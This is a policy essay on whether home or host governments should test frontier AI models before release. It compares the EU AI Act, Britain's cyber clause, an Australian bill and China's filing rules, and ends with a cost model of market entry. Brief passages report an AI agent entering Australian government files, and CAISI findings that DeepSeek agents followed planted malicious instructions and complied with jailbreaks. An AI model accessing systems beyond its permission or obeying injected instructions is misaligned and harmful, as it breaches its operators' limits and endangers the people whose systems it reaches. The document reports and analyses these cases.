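Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the EU, as a host, could regulate these models under its own law. One argument is that the AI Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so it might cover a model that never leaves a server in California. Even then, Kwon and Casper note, the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, European regulators would mostly see the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures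 at a high level.

So the case for home testing is strongest here, but no American law yet requires the test, and host countries gain very little from it in practice. If CAISI found that a model in internal use could break into power grids, its published agreements would not require it to tell the countries whose grids were at risk.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

A host country that finds a problem after release can still block a model offered over the internet, but it can't block an open-weight model, because people already have copies. Only the developer's home government can forbid publication of the weights, so for a test of an open-weight model to prevent anything, it has to happen in the home country before publication.

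British officials accept the premises. *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that "released models cannot be recalled". In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Neither concluded that Britain should leave the testing to others. Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's paraphrase, to give independent testers access before release.

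The American government may not have the legal power to stop an open release. Just Security predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a statute. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received might work in practice, since a company barred from giving foreigners access to a model presumably cannot post it for anyone to download. But the published information about the American framework suggests that its testers would not examine such a model, because the framework does not cover open models.

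A home government may also test for threats to itself and miss harm abroad. A common argument for relying on its tests is that its own people face the same model, so it has every reason to test well. This is largely true of an open-weight release, because everyone gets the same file. The argument holds for dangers that spread or that any attacker could direct at the home country. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Americans as much as Kenyans. But an American tester has little reason to check whether a model is unusually good at writing scam messages in Swahili or knows the control software of a power company in Brazil.

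### Secret tests and secret findings

Testers cannot investigate some of the most serious questions about a model without secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, they may need to know how governments have made nerve agents, and they need a secure place to run the test. In the June plan that Khan examines, OpenAI says the US federal government has assets that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A foreign tester without these assets would run a weaker test and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

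Khan accepts that the assets are real but doubts that the government can readily use them. The clearances, data-sharing arrangements and links between agencies that a model test would need do not exist in usable form, and Khan thinks getting intelligence to the testers may be harder than gathering it. Britain and France also have weapons laboratories and intelligence services, so the argument from secret knowledge favours some host governments too. A country without such knowledge would do well to rely on a better-informed government, but that need not be the developer's.

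A host country that relies on a secret test receives a verdict without the evidence, whoever runs the test, and the home government owes it no explanation. After the June order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) objected that users outside the United States had lost access without prior notice. Fortune (2026) reports that for European politicians the episode confirmed an old fear that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. The EU's cybersecurity agency was waiting for access to Mythos at the time. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). American officials have to answer to Congress, the courts and voters, at least in principle, but foreign users, such as a hospital in Lyon, have little influence over them.

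Testing a hacking model may also produce a list of unknown flaws in software used worldwide. The government that gets the list first can have the flaws fixed or use them to spy. The June order favours fixing them. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). But the NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, also breaks into foreign systems. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it with a hacking tool. Someone stole the tool and published it in 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack, which used it, disrupted British hospitals.

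American companies and agencies also run Windows, so the US government has a strong reason to fix most of the flaws an AI model finds in it. It has much less reason to fix flaws in software used mainly abroad. Ilves's complaint on behalf of Europe is more about delay than espionage. If European institutions do not know which flaws the models are finding, they cannot help European operators fix them before an attacker finds the same ones.

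### The risk of theft

An unreleased frontier model is worth stealing, especially the version without safeguards that testers prefer, and each additional tester gives thieves another way to get it. Suppose, for illustration, that each testing body independently has a 1% chance of letting a given model leak. Using thirty testers instead of one would then raise the chance of a leak from 1% to about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). On this view, only one government should do the testing, and it should be the one that already protects the developer.

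The sum assumes that every tester is equally likely to leak and has something to leak. A foreign team that sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers never holds a copy of the weights. It could still leak a password or a set of dangerous answers, but the harm would be more limited. Brundage and colleagues suggest further precautions, such as showing the most sensitive material only to part of the team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

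Developers' own conduct also weakens the argument. Anthropic gave selected banks and technology companies access to the Mythos preview while the EU's institutions had none. These partners presumably had less access than a government tester would want. Still, a company that has given dozens of partners access to a model cannot easily argue that access for one competent foreign laboratory is too risky.

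The main issue is competence, and Ilves partly agrees with the developers about it. Ilves says the EU has legal authority but no secure laboratory that companies and security agencies would trust with a sensitive model, whereas Britain has built one. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that British officials were running their own tests on Mythos when European authorities had almost no insight into it. Neither Britain nor the EU was the home government. The risk of theft is a good reason to use only a few, careful testers, but a careful host country can be one of them.

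### What would keep a home government honest

Defenders of home testing can argue that the home government's own interests and scrutiny from others will make it test properly, whether or not it is generous to foreigners.

Home and foreign users are less certain to get the same model when it is sold as a service than when its weights are open. The June letter to Anthropic barred only foreigners, and Mythos 5 came back first to selected American organisations. A government willing to treat foreign users separately could restrict their access to a model it thinks is too useful to share, or accept a risk for them that it would not accept at home.

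Defenders also argue that foreign customers will leave a developer whose government tests badly, and that the developer's complaints will lead the government to improve the test. There is some evidence that this pressure exists. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that American restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese developers, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. But these customers would be leaving over a visible risk, that Washington might cut them off. They cannot see a weak test and may learn of it only after an accident, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. Until then, lost sales push a government towards fewer restrictions and faster approval rather than better testing.

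Outside auditing seems more promising because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow it to be deployed. A private auditor with access to the developer's records could give several governments that confidence at once, and a finding that contradicted the official test would embarrass whoever ran that test.

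Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. These auditors would also be checking companies rather than governments, and nobody has proposed letting a private firm, let alone a foreign one, inspect the classified tests that the NSA helps to run. An audit can therefore expose a weak test of a model's ordinary safeguards, but it would probably miss a weak test of the abilities that governments worry about most.

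### When the two governments distrust each other

The arguments so far have mostly concerned allies, but the host could also be the United States and the developer a Chinese company such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The Chinese government has more power over Moonshot than the US government has over Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. This power does not make Chinese tests the most reliable in the world, so legal power over a developer is not enough to make a government's tests reliable.

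No American official would rely on a Chinese government test. CAISI's mandate includes investigating malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs it to look for threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad". American officials partly suspect the Chinese government itself, so its test cannot reassure them. China can inspect Moonshot's internal models, but this does not help the United States because Beijing would not share what it found. Those secret findings would also worry American officials, who could not check them and would wonder what Beijing had done with any software flaws. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days.

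The risk of theft gives the United States no reason to hold back either, because once Moonshot publishes a model's weights there is nothing left to steal. American and British testers can examine the published model without permission, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. Only Beijing can stop a Chinese open-weight model before publication, so Americans are safer if Beijing tests for the worst dangers, whatever they think of its motives. Its own interest should be enough to make it test for pathogen risks, since an epidemic would spread to China. It may not be enough for hacking, because Beijing might welcome a model that was good at breaking into American networks.

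When the roles are reversed, China is hardly a host in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their leading models there. It therefore cannot threaten their sales or speak for local customers, yet an attacker anywhere could use an American model against Chinese hospitals. *Beyond Training* finds this gap in every country's domestic rules. The theft argument is also strongest here. Protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries is stated White House policy, and no administration would show an unreleased model to Chinese government testers. Beijing would have good reason to see the NSA's secret tests of hacking ability as weapons trials, and it could learn from an American all-clear only that Americans felt safe.

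In Doha, Metreweli also called for crisis hotlines with China on AI. The home government could use a hotline to send a warning without any test data, and a warning takes less trust to accept than an assurance that a model is safe. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had turned out to be dangerous, Beijing could believe it because the admission would hurt an American company and embarrass the officials who had let the model through.

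## How countries of use can require tests of foreign models

A host country that does not want to rely on the home government's test can make testing a condition of doing business on its territory. For example, the British Parliament can forbid a San Francisco company to sell a model in Britain, or forbid a British water company to use it, until the developer has met British testing requirements. Parliament can do this even though it cannot order the developer to open its San Francisco laboratory to inspectors.

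A host country's laws have trouble reaching what a developer does elsewhere. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in the English courts, partly for training an image generator on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that part of the case after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Stability AI's London headquarters did not help Getty. A host country's testing law therefore has to be tied to a local event, such as a sale, a public launch or a local company's decision to use the model.

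The EU and China have laws in force that can require tests of foreign models. Britain and Australia proposed similar laws in 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the British clause, and *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) describes the Australian bill.

| | What triggers the duty | Who tests | Before release? | Access owed | Penalty |
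|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | The developer; the AI Office if it decides to | The developer's test, yes; the AI Office's, not necessarily | Documents, the model, its code and weights | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| UK clause | Use of the model by an essential service | The government, or the developer on its orders | No link to release | Inspection at the government's discretion, on Smith's reading | Sanctions |
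| Australian bill | Operating in Australia as a frontier AI company | An independent evaluator | Mills gives no timing | Access for the evaluator; rapid notice of incidents | Mills gives none |
| Chinese filing rules | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | The provider, then the regulator | Yes | Explanations of data and algorithms, and technical help | Suspension; blocking of services from abroad |

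### The EU makes the developer test

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the European market. A company based outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, which gives the AI Office someone in the EU to question. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so the AI Office can find out about a model while it is still in training.

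The developer itself then has to evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and deliberate attacks, and document the results. This is a legal duty, whereas testing in Britain and the United States is voluntary. Mills objects that the EU has not specified which methods would satisfy this duty. That is true of the Act, but the code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives signatories much more detail. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act and must show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

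Signatories also promise to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. The code exempts them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. If the standard for a qualified evaluator is very demanding, few evaluators will meet it, and more developers can truthfully report that they found none.

The AI Office has started to write that definition. On 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would score evaluators on their expertise and on their managerial, financial and operational independence from the developer. Participants asked how it would score financial and managerial independence, which matters because an evaluator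 often depends on the developer for a fee, computing power or access to the next model. The AI Office published its answers in October as its current views, which may change.

The criteria the Commission describes cover skill and independence but not nationality, so a private evaluator in California could presumably do the work for an American developer and meet the European expectation. Article 39 of the Act, on foreign assessment bodies, covers high-risk AI systems and does not settle whether a foreign government's test would count.

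The AI Office can also test models itself. It normally first asks the developer for documents and information. It can then evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Mills reports that the Commission can demand source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and internal systems, and that the developer must remove technical restrictions that get in the way. On paper, this is much deeper access than government testers usually get by agreement. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

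Suppose an American company plans to launch a model in Europe in March. It notifies the Commission during training, tests the model over the winter, hires an outside evaluator and, if it has signed the code, sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the launch. The AI Office finds the report's section on cyberattacks thin. In April it asks for the underlying results, and in June, still unsatisfied, it begins its own evaluation. By then Europeans have been using the model for three months. The Commission could still order the company to withdraw the model, but no provision of the Act would have delayed the launch.

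The EU requires a test before release and has a government tester, but that tester does not have to carry out the required test. The developer of a general-purpose model has to assess the risks, reduce them and document what it did, but it does not need an official's approval before launch. European officials sometimes make this sound more like the prior approval that medicines need. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that companies have to prove their services are safe to operate in the EU, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

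These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendments mainly postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must still test their general-purpose models.

The maximum fine for a developer that breaks these rules, or refuses the AI Office access, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Act's better-known 7% ceiling, which Mills also mentions, applies to banned uses of AI. For a developer with large European sales, an order to withdraw the model could easily cost more than the fine. Neither the fine nor a withdrawal order would put much pressure on a company that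 never enters the European market.

### Britain's clause reaches developers through their customers

Britain has the more experienced government tester but no legal right to test. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, was the first official confirmation that AISI had kept its early access after the September dispute. AISI's scientists were testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said that keeping this access had taken weeks of work with the companies and the US government, including at a gathering of developers in Scotland and talks at the UN in New York. The statement is better evidence than the press reports of a reversal in Washington. It also shows how much British access depends on the US government's goodwill.

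The government did not respond with a law on testing frontier models. Narayan, who opposes compulsory tests, had said at the Labour Party conference that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Ministers turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water. In a July debate, parliamentarians had complained that this bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*).

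Some early proposals for closing this gap were drastic. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes a list of amendments from August that would have required regulated AI services to prove that they could neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No test could prove this, because a failed attack may only reflect weak elicitation. A model that is good at repairing software must also be good at finding flaws, which an attacker can use. Taken literally, the requirement would therefore have kept the most useful models out of the services the bill protects.

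On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again. In a similar statement a week earlier, Narayan spoke of reporting near misses and sharing lessons but did not propose that the bill require developers to test their models.

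Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The bill would cover these companies through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, or a product built on an open-weight model, the model and its developer could both count as a "critical supplier" to an essential service.

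These two accounts are compatible because Telecompaper describes what the government wants the powers for, while Smith, a critic of the clause, describes the most a minister could do with them. A minister who wants to understand an incident may well need to inspect the model that caused it. The scope of the powers depends largely on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers would write after consulting industry. These rules could limit the powers to investigations after an incident or set up regular testing of any model that runs in a power station.

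Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not create a test before release. A developer becomes a supplier when an essential service uses its model, and by then the model is usually on general sale. A model that spread among British consumers but stayed out of hospitals, utilities and data centres could escape the clause. But the clause targets the places where a failure would do the most damage, and it could cover a model that a developer supplies to a British utility and never offers to the public.

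The sanctions would also work better on some developers than on others. As introduced in November 2025, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. If ministers applied the same ceiling to AI developers, OpenAI would have to take it seriously, because it has staff and paying customers in Britain. Moonshot might not, because a British firm can download a Kimi model without paying or telling the company, which may have no assets in Britain for a court to seize. The government's practical remedy would then be to act against the British user. The August amendment list included a power to make essential services stop using technology from companies that the government considers a security risk.

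Smith also objected to the procedure, because the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. That is little time for a power that would apply to companies worldwide, though the later consultation would give developers another chance to argue about the details.

The clause did not satisfy MPs who wanted a testing law. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan in July, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists what British regulation lacks, including statutory powers for access to models, safety evidence before release, controls on use inside the company, a power to stop a model, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A clause that depends on what British utilities buy would supply few of these. It might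 give the government access to some models, but generally after release and only where an essential service was involved.

### Australia's bill and the limits of a local trigger

Australia's proposal goes further than Britain's because it targets frontier AI companies themselves. Those operating in Australia would have to notify the government quickly of incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models. The legislation had not passed when Mills described it on 11 November.

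"Independent" could mean a private firm that the developer hires, a firm that the government picks, or the public AI safety institute that Australia announced in November 2025. A private firm working for the developer might give the government only a summary, while an Australian government tester could design its own tests and share the results with AISI or CAISI. The law's value would also depend on when the testing took place. If evaluators could examine a model only after its launch, Australia would get better information about products its citizens already used. If they had to finish before the launch, the law would do more than the EU's, because a company would have to let outsiders examine its model before selling it.

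Support for the bill grew after an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an older Medicare data portal. Mills says officials cited the incident as evidence that voluntary arrangements were not enough. Breese mentions similar reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in the United States and Canada.

The Medicare case supports the duty to report incidents, since a government needs to know quickly when an agent has entered its systems. It supports testing less clearly, because an agent working on a server in California can attack an Australian website whether or not its developer sells anything in Australia. The bill would presumably apply to OpenAI, which has Australian customers, but it would not apply to a developer that did no business in Australia.

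### China reviews public services before launch

China comes closest to requiring government clearance before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers nearly any public chatbot. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

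The provider first tests its own service. A technical standard from February 2024 required it to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Officials then review the filing and test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot.

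These numbers amount to a pass mark, which AISI's tests do not have. A pass mark is easier to set for the Chinese standard because it is mostly about what a model says. The risks it covers include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy. An examiner can read an answer and judge whether it is acceptable. Judging how much a model would help a skilled attacker break into a power grid is much harder, so a model could score well on the Chinese test and still be dangerous in the ways that most worry AISI and CAISI.

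China's regulator can ask a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and the provider must give technical help. Officials can respond to violations with penalties under the country's data and cybersecurity laws, issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service. If a service from abroad does not comply, the regulator can have it blocked. For a company with no Chinese assets, blocking is a stronger threat than a fine, because China already filters its citizens' internet traffic and can block a service without a foreign court.

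China's rules make it difficult to offer a foreign model, though they do not ban foreign models by name. Under the 2024 standard, a company that built its service on another developer's model had to choose one that the regulator had on file. A Chinese start-up could not build a public chatbot on an American open-weight model unless that model was on file. Apple chose Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access from China themselves. A foreign developer that did want to enter would have to train its model to meet Chinese rules on speech, and many would refuse even if the test were quick and cheap.

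China applies the strictest host-country test in the world mainly to Chinese models. By the end of 2024, China's regulator had 302 generative AI services on file. The rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, so as worded, they do not require a company to file before it posts a model's weights for foreigners to download. But a developer that also plans a Chinese chatbot will train the model to meet the filing requirements, and some effects of that training remain in the published weights. People in other countries may then get a model that has Chinese speech controls, even though no government has tested whether it gives help with weapons.

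### Open-weight models need no permission

Any government with enough computing power can test a published open-weight model without the developer's knowledge. American and British testers tested Kimi K3, which is such a model. Testers have white-box access for as long as they like and can run secret tests on their own secure machines, but they do not get the training data, the company's own test results or the versions that staff use internally. If a Chinese company sells a model only through its own servers, testers can usually get only black-box access.

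For example, on 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models.

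The figures were useful to anyone deciding whether to give a DeepSeek agent access to email or company files, but they came too late to affect the models' release. By then, the original R1 had been available for more than eight months, and V3.1, the newest of the three, for about six weeks. With more staff and automated tests, a government might cut the delay to days, but people can copy the weights within minutes of publication.

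CAISI was also judging foreign competitors of the companies it works with at home. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Mills also cites an Associated Press report from November 2026 that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the agency's independence. A third country such as Brazil might reasonably wonder whether CAISI had picked the comparisons that made American models look best. That country's own testers can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the work, which they could not do with a closed model. They may struggle to match CAISI's test set-up exactly, but they can check whether the large differences hold up.

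A host government can also put duties on the developer of an open-weight model. The AI Act excuses many open-source developers from its paperwork, but developers of models with systemic risk must still evaluate them before release. A foreign developer might try to avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider under its July 2025 guidelines.

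The duty to evaluate then passes to a company that did not build the model and may know little about its training. That company has the weights, so it can test the model or pay someone else to do it, and it is subject to European courts. If testing is too expensive, it can choose another model. The duty does not affect a European who downloads the weights at home or an attacker who is not selling a product.

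## What a country risks by demanding its own test

A testing law does a host country little good if developers respond by not releasing their best models there. In December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this risk as a reason not to pass such a law.

### The British argument of December 2026

According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might require it and then lose access to the models. He added that no single country could pass such a law on its own, since much of the race in AI is between the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

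Reynolds confused the pace of AI development with the testing of finished models. A British law could hardly slow laboratories in San Francisco or Beijing. A duty to test has the smaller purpose of finding out what a model can do before people in Britain use it. The warning about lost access is the more serious objection, because it applies to even a modest testing law.

The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent testing before release. The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that she said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks", including faster development of chemical and biological weapons. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she compared the testing she wanted with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She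 also contrasted the AI Security Institute's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, of which it is about 0.004%.

Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) describes Metreweli as asking companies to bring in outsiders while they can still fix problems. So she and Reynolds could technically both get what they want, if testing became normal without a statute. But her comparison is hard to reconcile with his position, because safety checks are compulsory for aircraft makers and drug companies.

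Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Chi Onwurah, another Labour MP, also wants stronger domestic rules. The committee warned in its November report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. The committee does not think a British law would be enough and also wants an international convention.

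Ministers prefer to act internationally, through Britain's G20 presidency and a proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety, but they have not ruled out acting sooner. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to keep the option of introducing protections before the talks end. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". So the two sides mostly disagree about what Britain should do while the talks continue.

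### What a regulator could cost the AI Security Institute

Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that British officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. This worry is narrower than Reynolds's.

A weakly drafted testing law could leave Britain with less access to AI models than it now gets by asking. AISI receives material that no law obliges companies to provide, such as unreleased models and versions with the safeguards turned off. Companies will share this more freely with a tester that cannot punish them. If a bad result could lead to a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would want to check everything it handed over, and it might provide only what the law listed.

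The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that AISI should not become a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The institute still recommends a narrow bill on frontier AI safety, so it would have separate bodies do the testing and the enforcement. That might not reassure companies, which would expect anything they showed AISI to reach the regulator eventually. Parliament could forbid AISI to share its findings unless it discovered a severe danger, but the regulator would then lack some of the best evidence in the country.

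AISI has a lot to lose. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. The government told the Commons in May that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, Westminster Brief records. More recently, Constantin reports, two OpenAI tools beat the hardest of AISI's hacking tests in only five hours, which a government would want to know early.

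But AISI has lost access to models even though Britain had no compulsory test that might have provoked the companies. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried by reports that AISI could not get some models that developers had promised at Bletchley to share. In September 2026 it did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, while the White House was asking companies to delay AISI's access. A British law requiring tests would not have bound the White House, but it would have given the companies a legal reason to press for British access.

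### How often rules have kept models away

The best evidence on lost access comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It compares the availability of 375 language model releases in the United States, the EU and Britain, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap. The releases were made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%.

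Those shares work out to about 41 releases for the EU and 26 for Britain. The study counts 68 cases in all, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places. It tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 cases. For nine others, it cites factors such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Most of the regulatory trouble came from data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more difficulty than text models. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU but planned to release them in Britain, where the law is similar, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames the way the EU applies its data law. National regulators there can interpret it in contradictory ways, while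 Britain quickly settled whether Meta could use its data for training. However, OpenAI left out both Britain and the EU when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

If the same holds for testing, a country could lose fewer models by answering developers quickly than by asking less of them. GovAI's figures cannot confirm this, because neither Britain nor the EU made a government test a condition of release during those eight years. The EU required developers to test their own models only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce the requirement. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. In the first five months of 2026, when the requirement already applied, it found no public release that came late to either market. This is weak evidence against Reynolds, and it would be stronger if the Commission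 had been able to fine developers or if a government had run the tests.

The percentages also count minor and major models equally, and short delays the same as permanent absences. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of models' abilities, although critics of British regulation, including Smith, cite the 7% figure as a warning. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but European companies could build on it from the same day as American ones. Public sources are also an uncertain guide to why companies delay or withhold products, since a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it when a product was not ready.

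John Lidiard, one of the researchers, asks policymakers to treat delay as one factor when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). GovAI adds that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, because the US government's export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Britain could lose models this way even if it dropped every plan for a testing law.

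### When a developer would stay out

A simple model helps in judging how much a country can ask for. Let V be the profit a developer expects from selling a model in a country, before any costs of testing. C is the cost of complying with the country's test, D is the profit the developer loses for each week it has to wait, and T is the number of weeks the test holds up the launch. The developer enters the market if:

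V > C + D × T

Suppose a model sells for 50 weeks before a better one replaces it, so each week of delay costs a fiftieth of V. Suppose also that a test takes three weeks and costs the developer £8 million in staff time, computing power and legal advice. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Market (invented figures, £ million) | V | C | D per week | Total cost, 3-week delay | Total cost, 15-week delay |
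|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 8.6: enters | 11: stays out |
| One large country | 500 | 8 | 10 | 38: enters | 158: enters |
| Five small countries, each with its own test | 50 | 40 | 1 | 43: enters | 55: stays out |
| Five small countries sharing one test | 50 | 8 | 1 | 11: enters | 23: enters |

With a three-week delay, the developer earns only £1.4 million more by staying in the small country than by leaving. If the test cost £10 million instead of £8 million, the country would lose the model. The large country could impose compliance costs of up to £470 million before the developer did better by leaving. Each of the five small countries could impose no more than £9.4 million alone, but together they could impose up to £47 million if they shared a test.

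The small country's problem is mostly the cost C, which is about the same however many customers the country has. Sharing a test spreads that cost over five markets, and a developer that refused it would give up £50 million rather than £10 million. But every member has to require the test. If one lets the model in untested, the developer gives up less by refusing the others, and some citizens of those other countries will find a way to use the model through that member. The EU largely avoids this problem because its rules on general-purpose models apply throughout its single market.

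T counts only the weeks after the developer's planned launch date. If testers get the model three weeks before that date and finish on time, T is zero, and the small country's test costs the developer £8 million and causes no delay. Early access like AISI's therefore makes a compulsory test much cheaper for the developer, and a law that ended early access would raise the cost of the test it requires.

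D also depends on whether the developer delays the launch everywhere or only in the small country. A model that earns £100 million a week worldwide (another invented figure) would lose £300 million if the developer held back every launch for the small country's three-week test. No company would do that for a market worth £10 million. It would launch elsewhere first, so in practice a small country can delay a model only for its own users.

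### Five tests in turn or at once

If the five small countries each insist on their own three-week test, the developer waits three weeks when the tests run at the same time. Running them one after another takes 15 weeks, nearly a third of the model's selling life.

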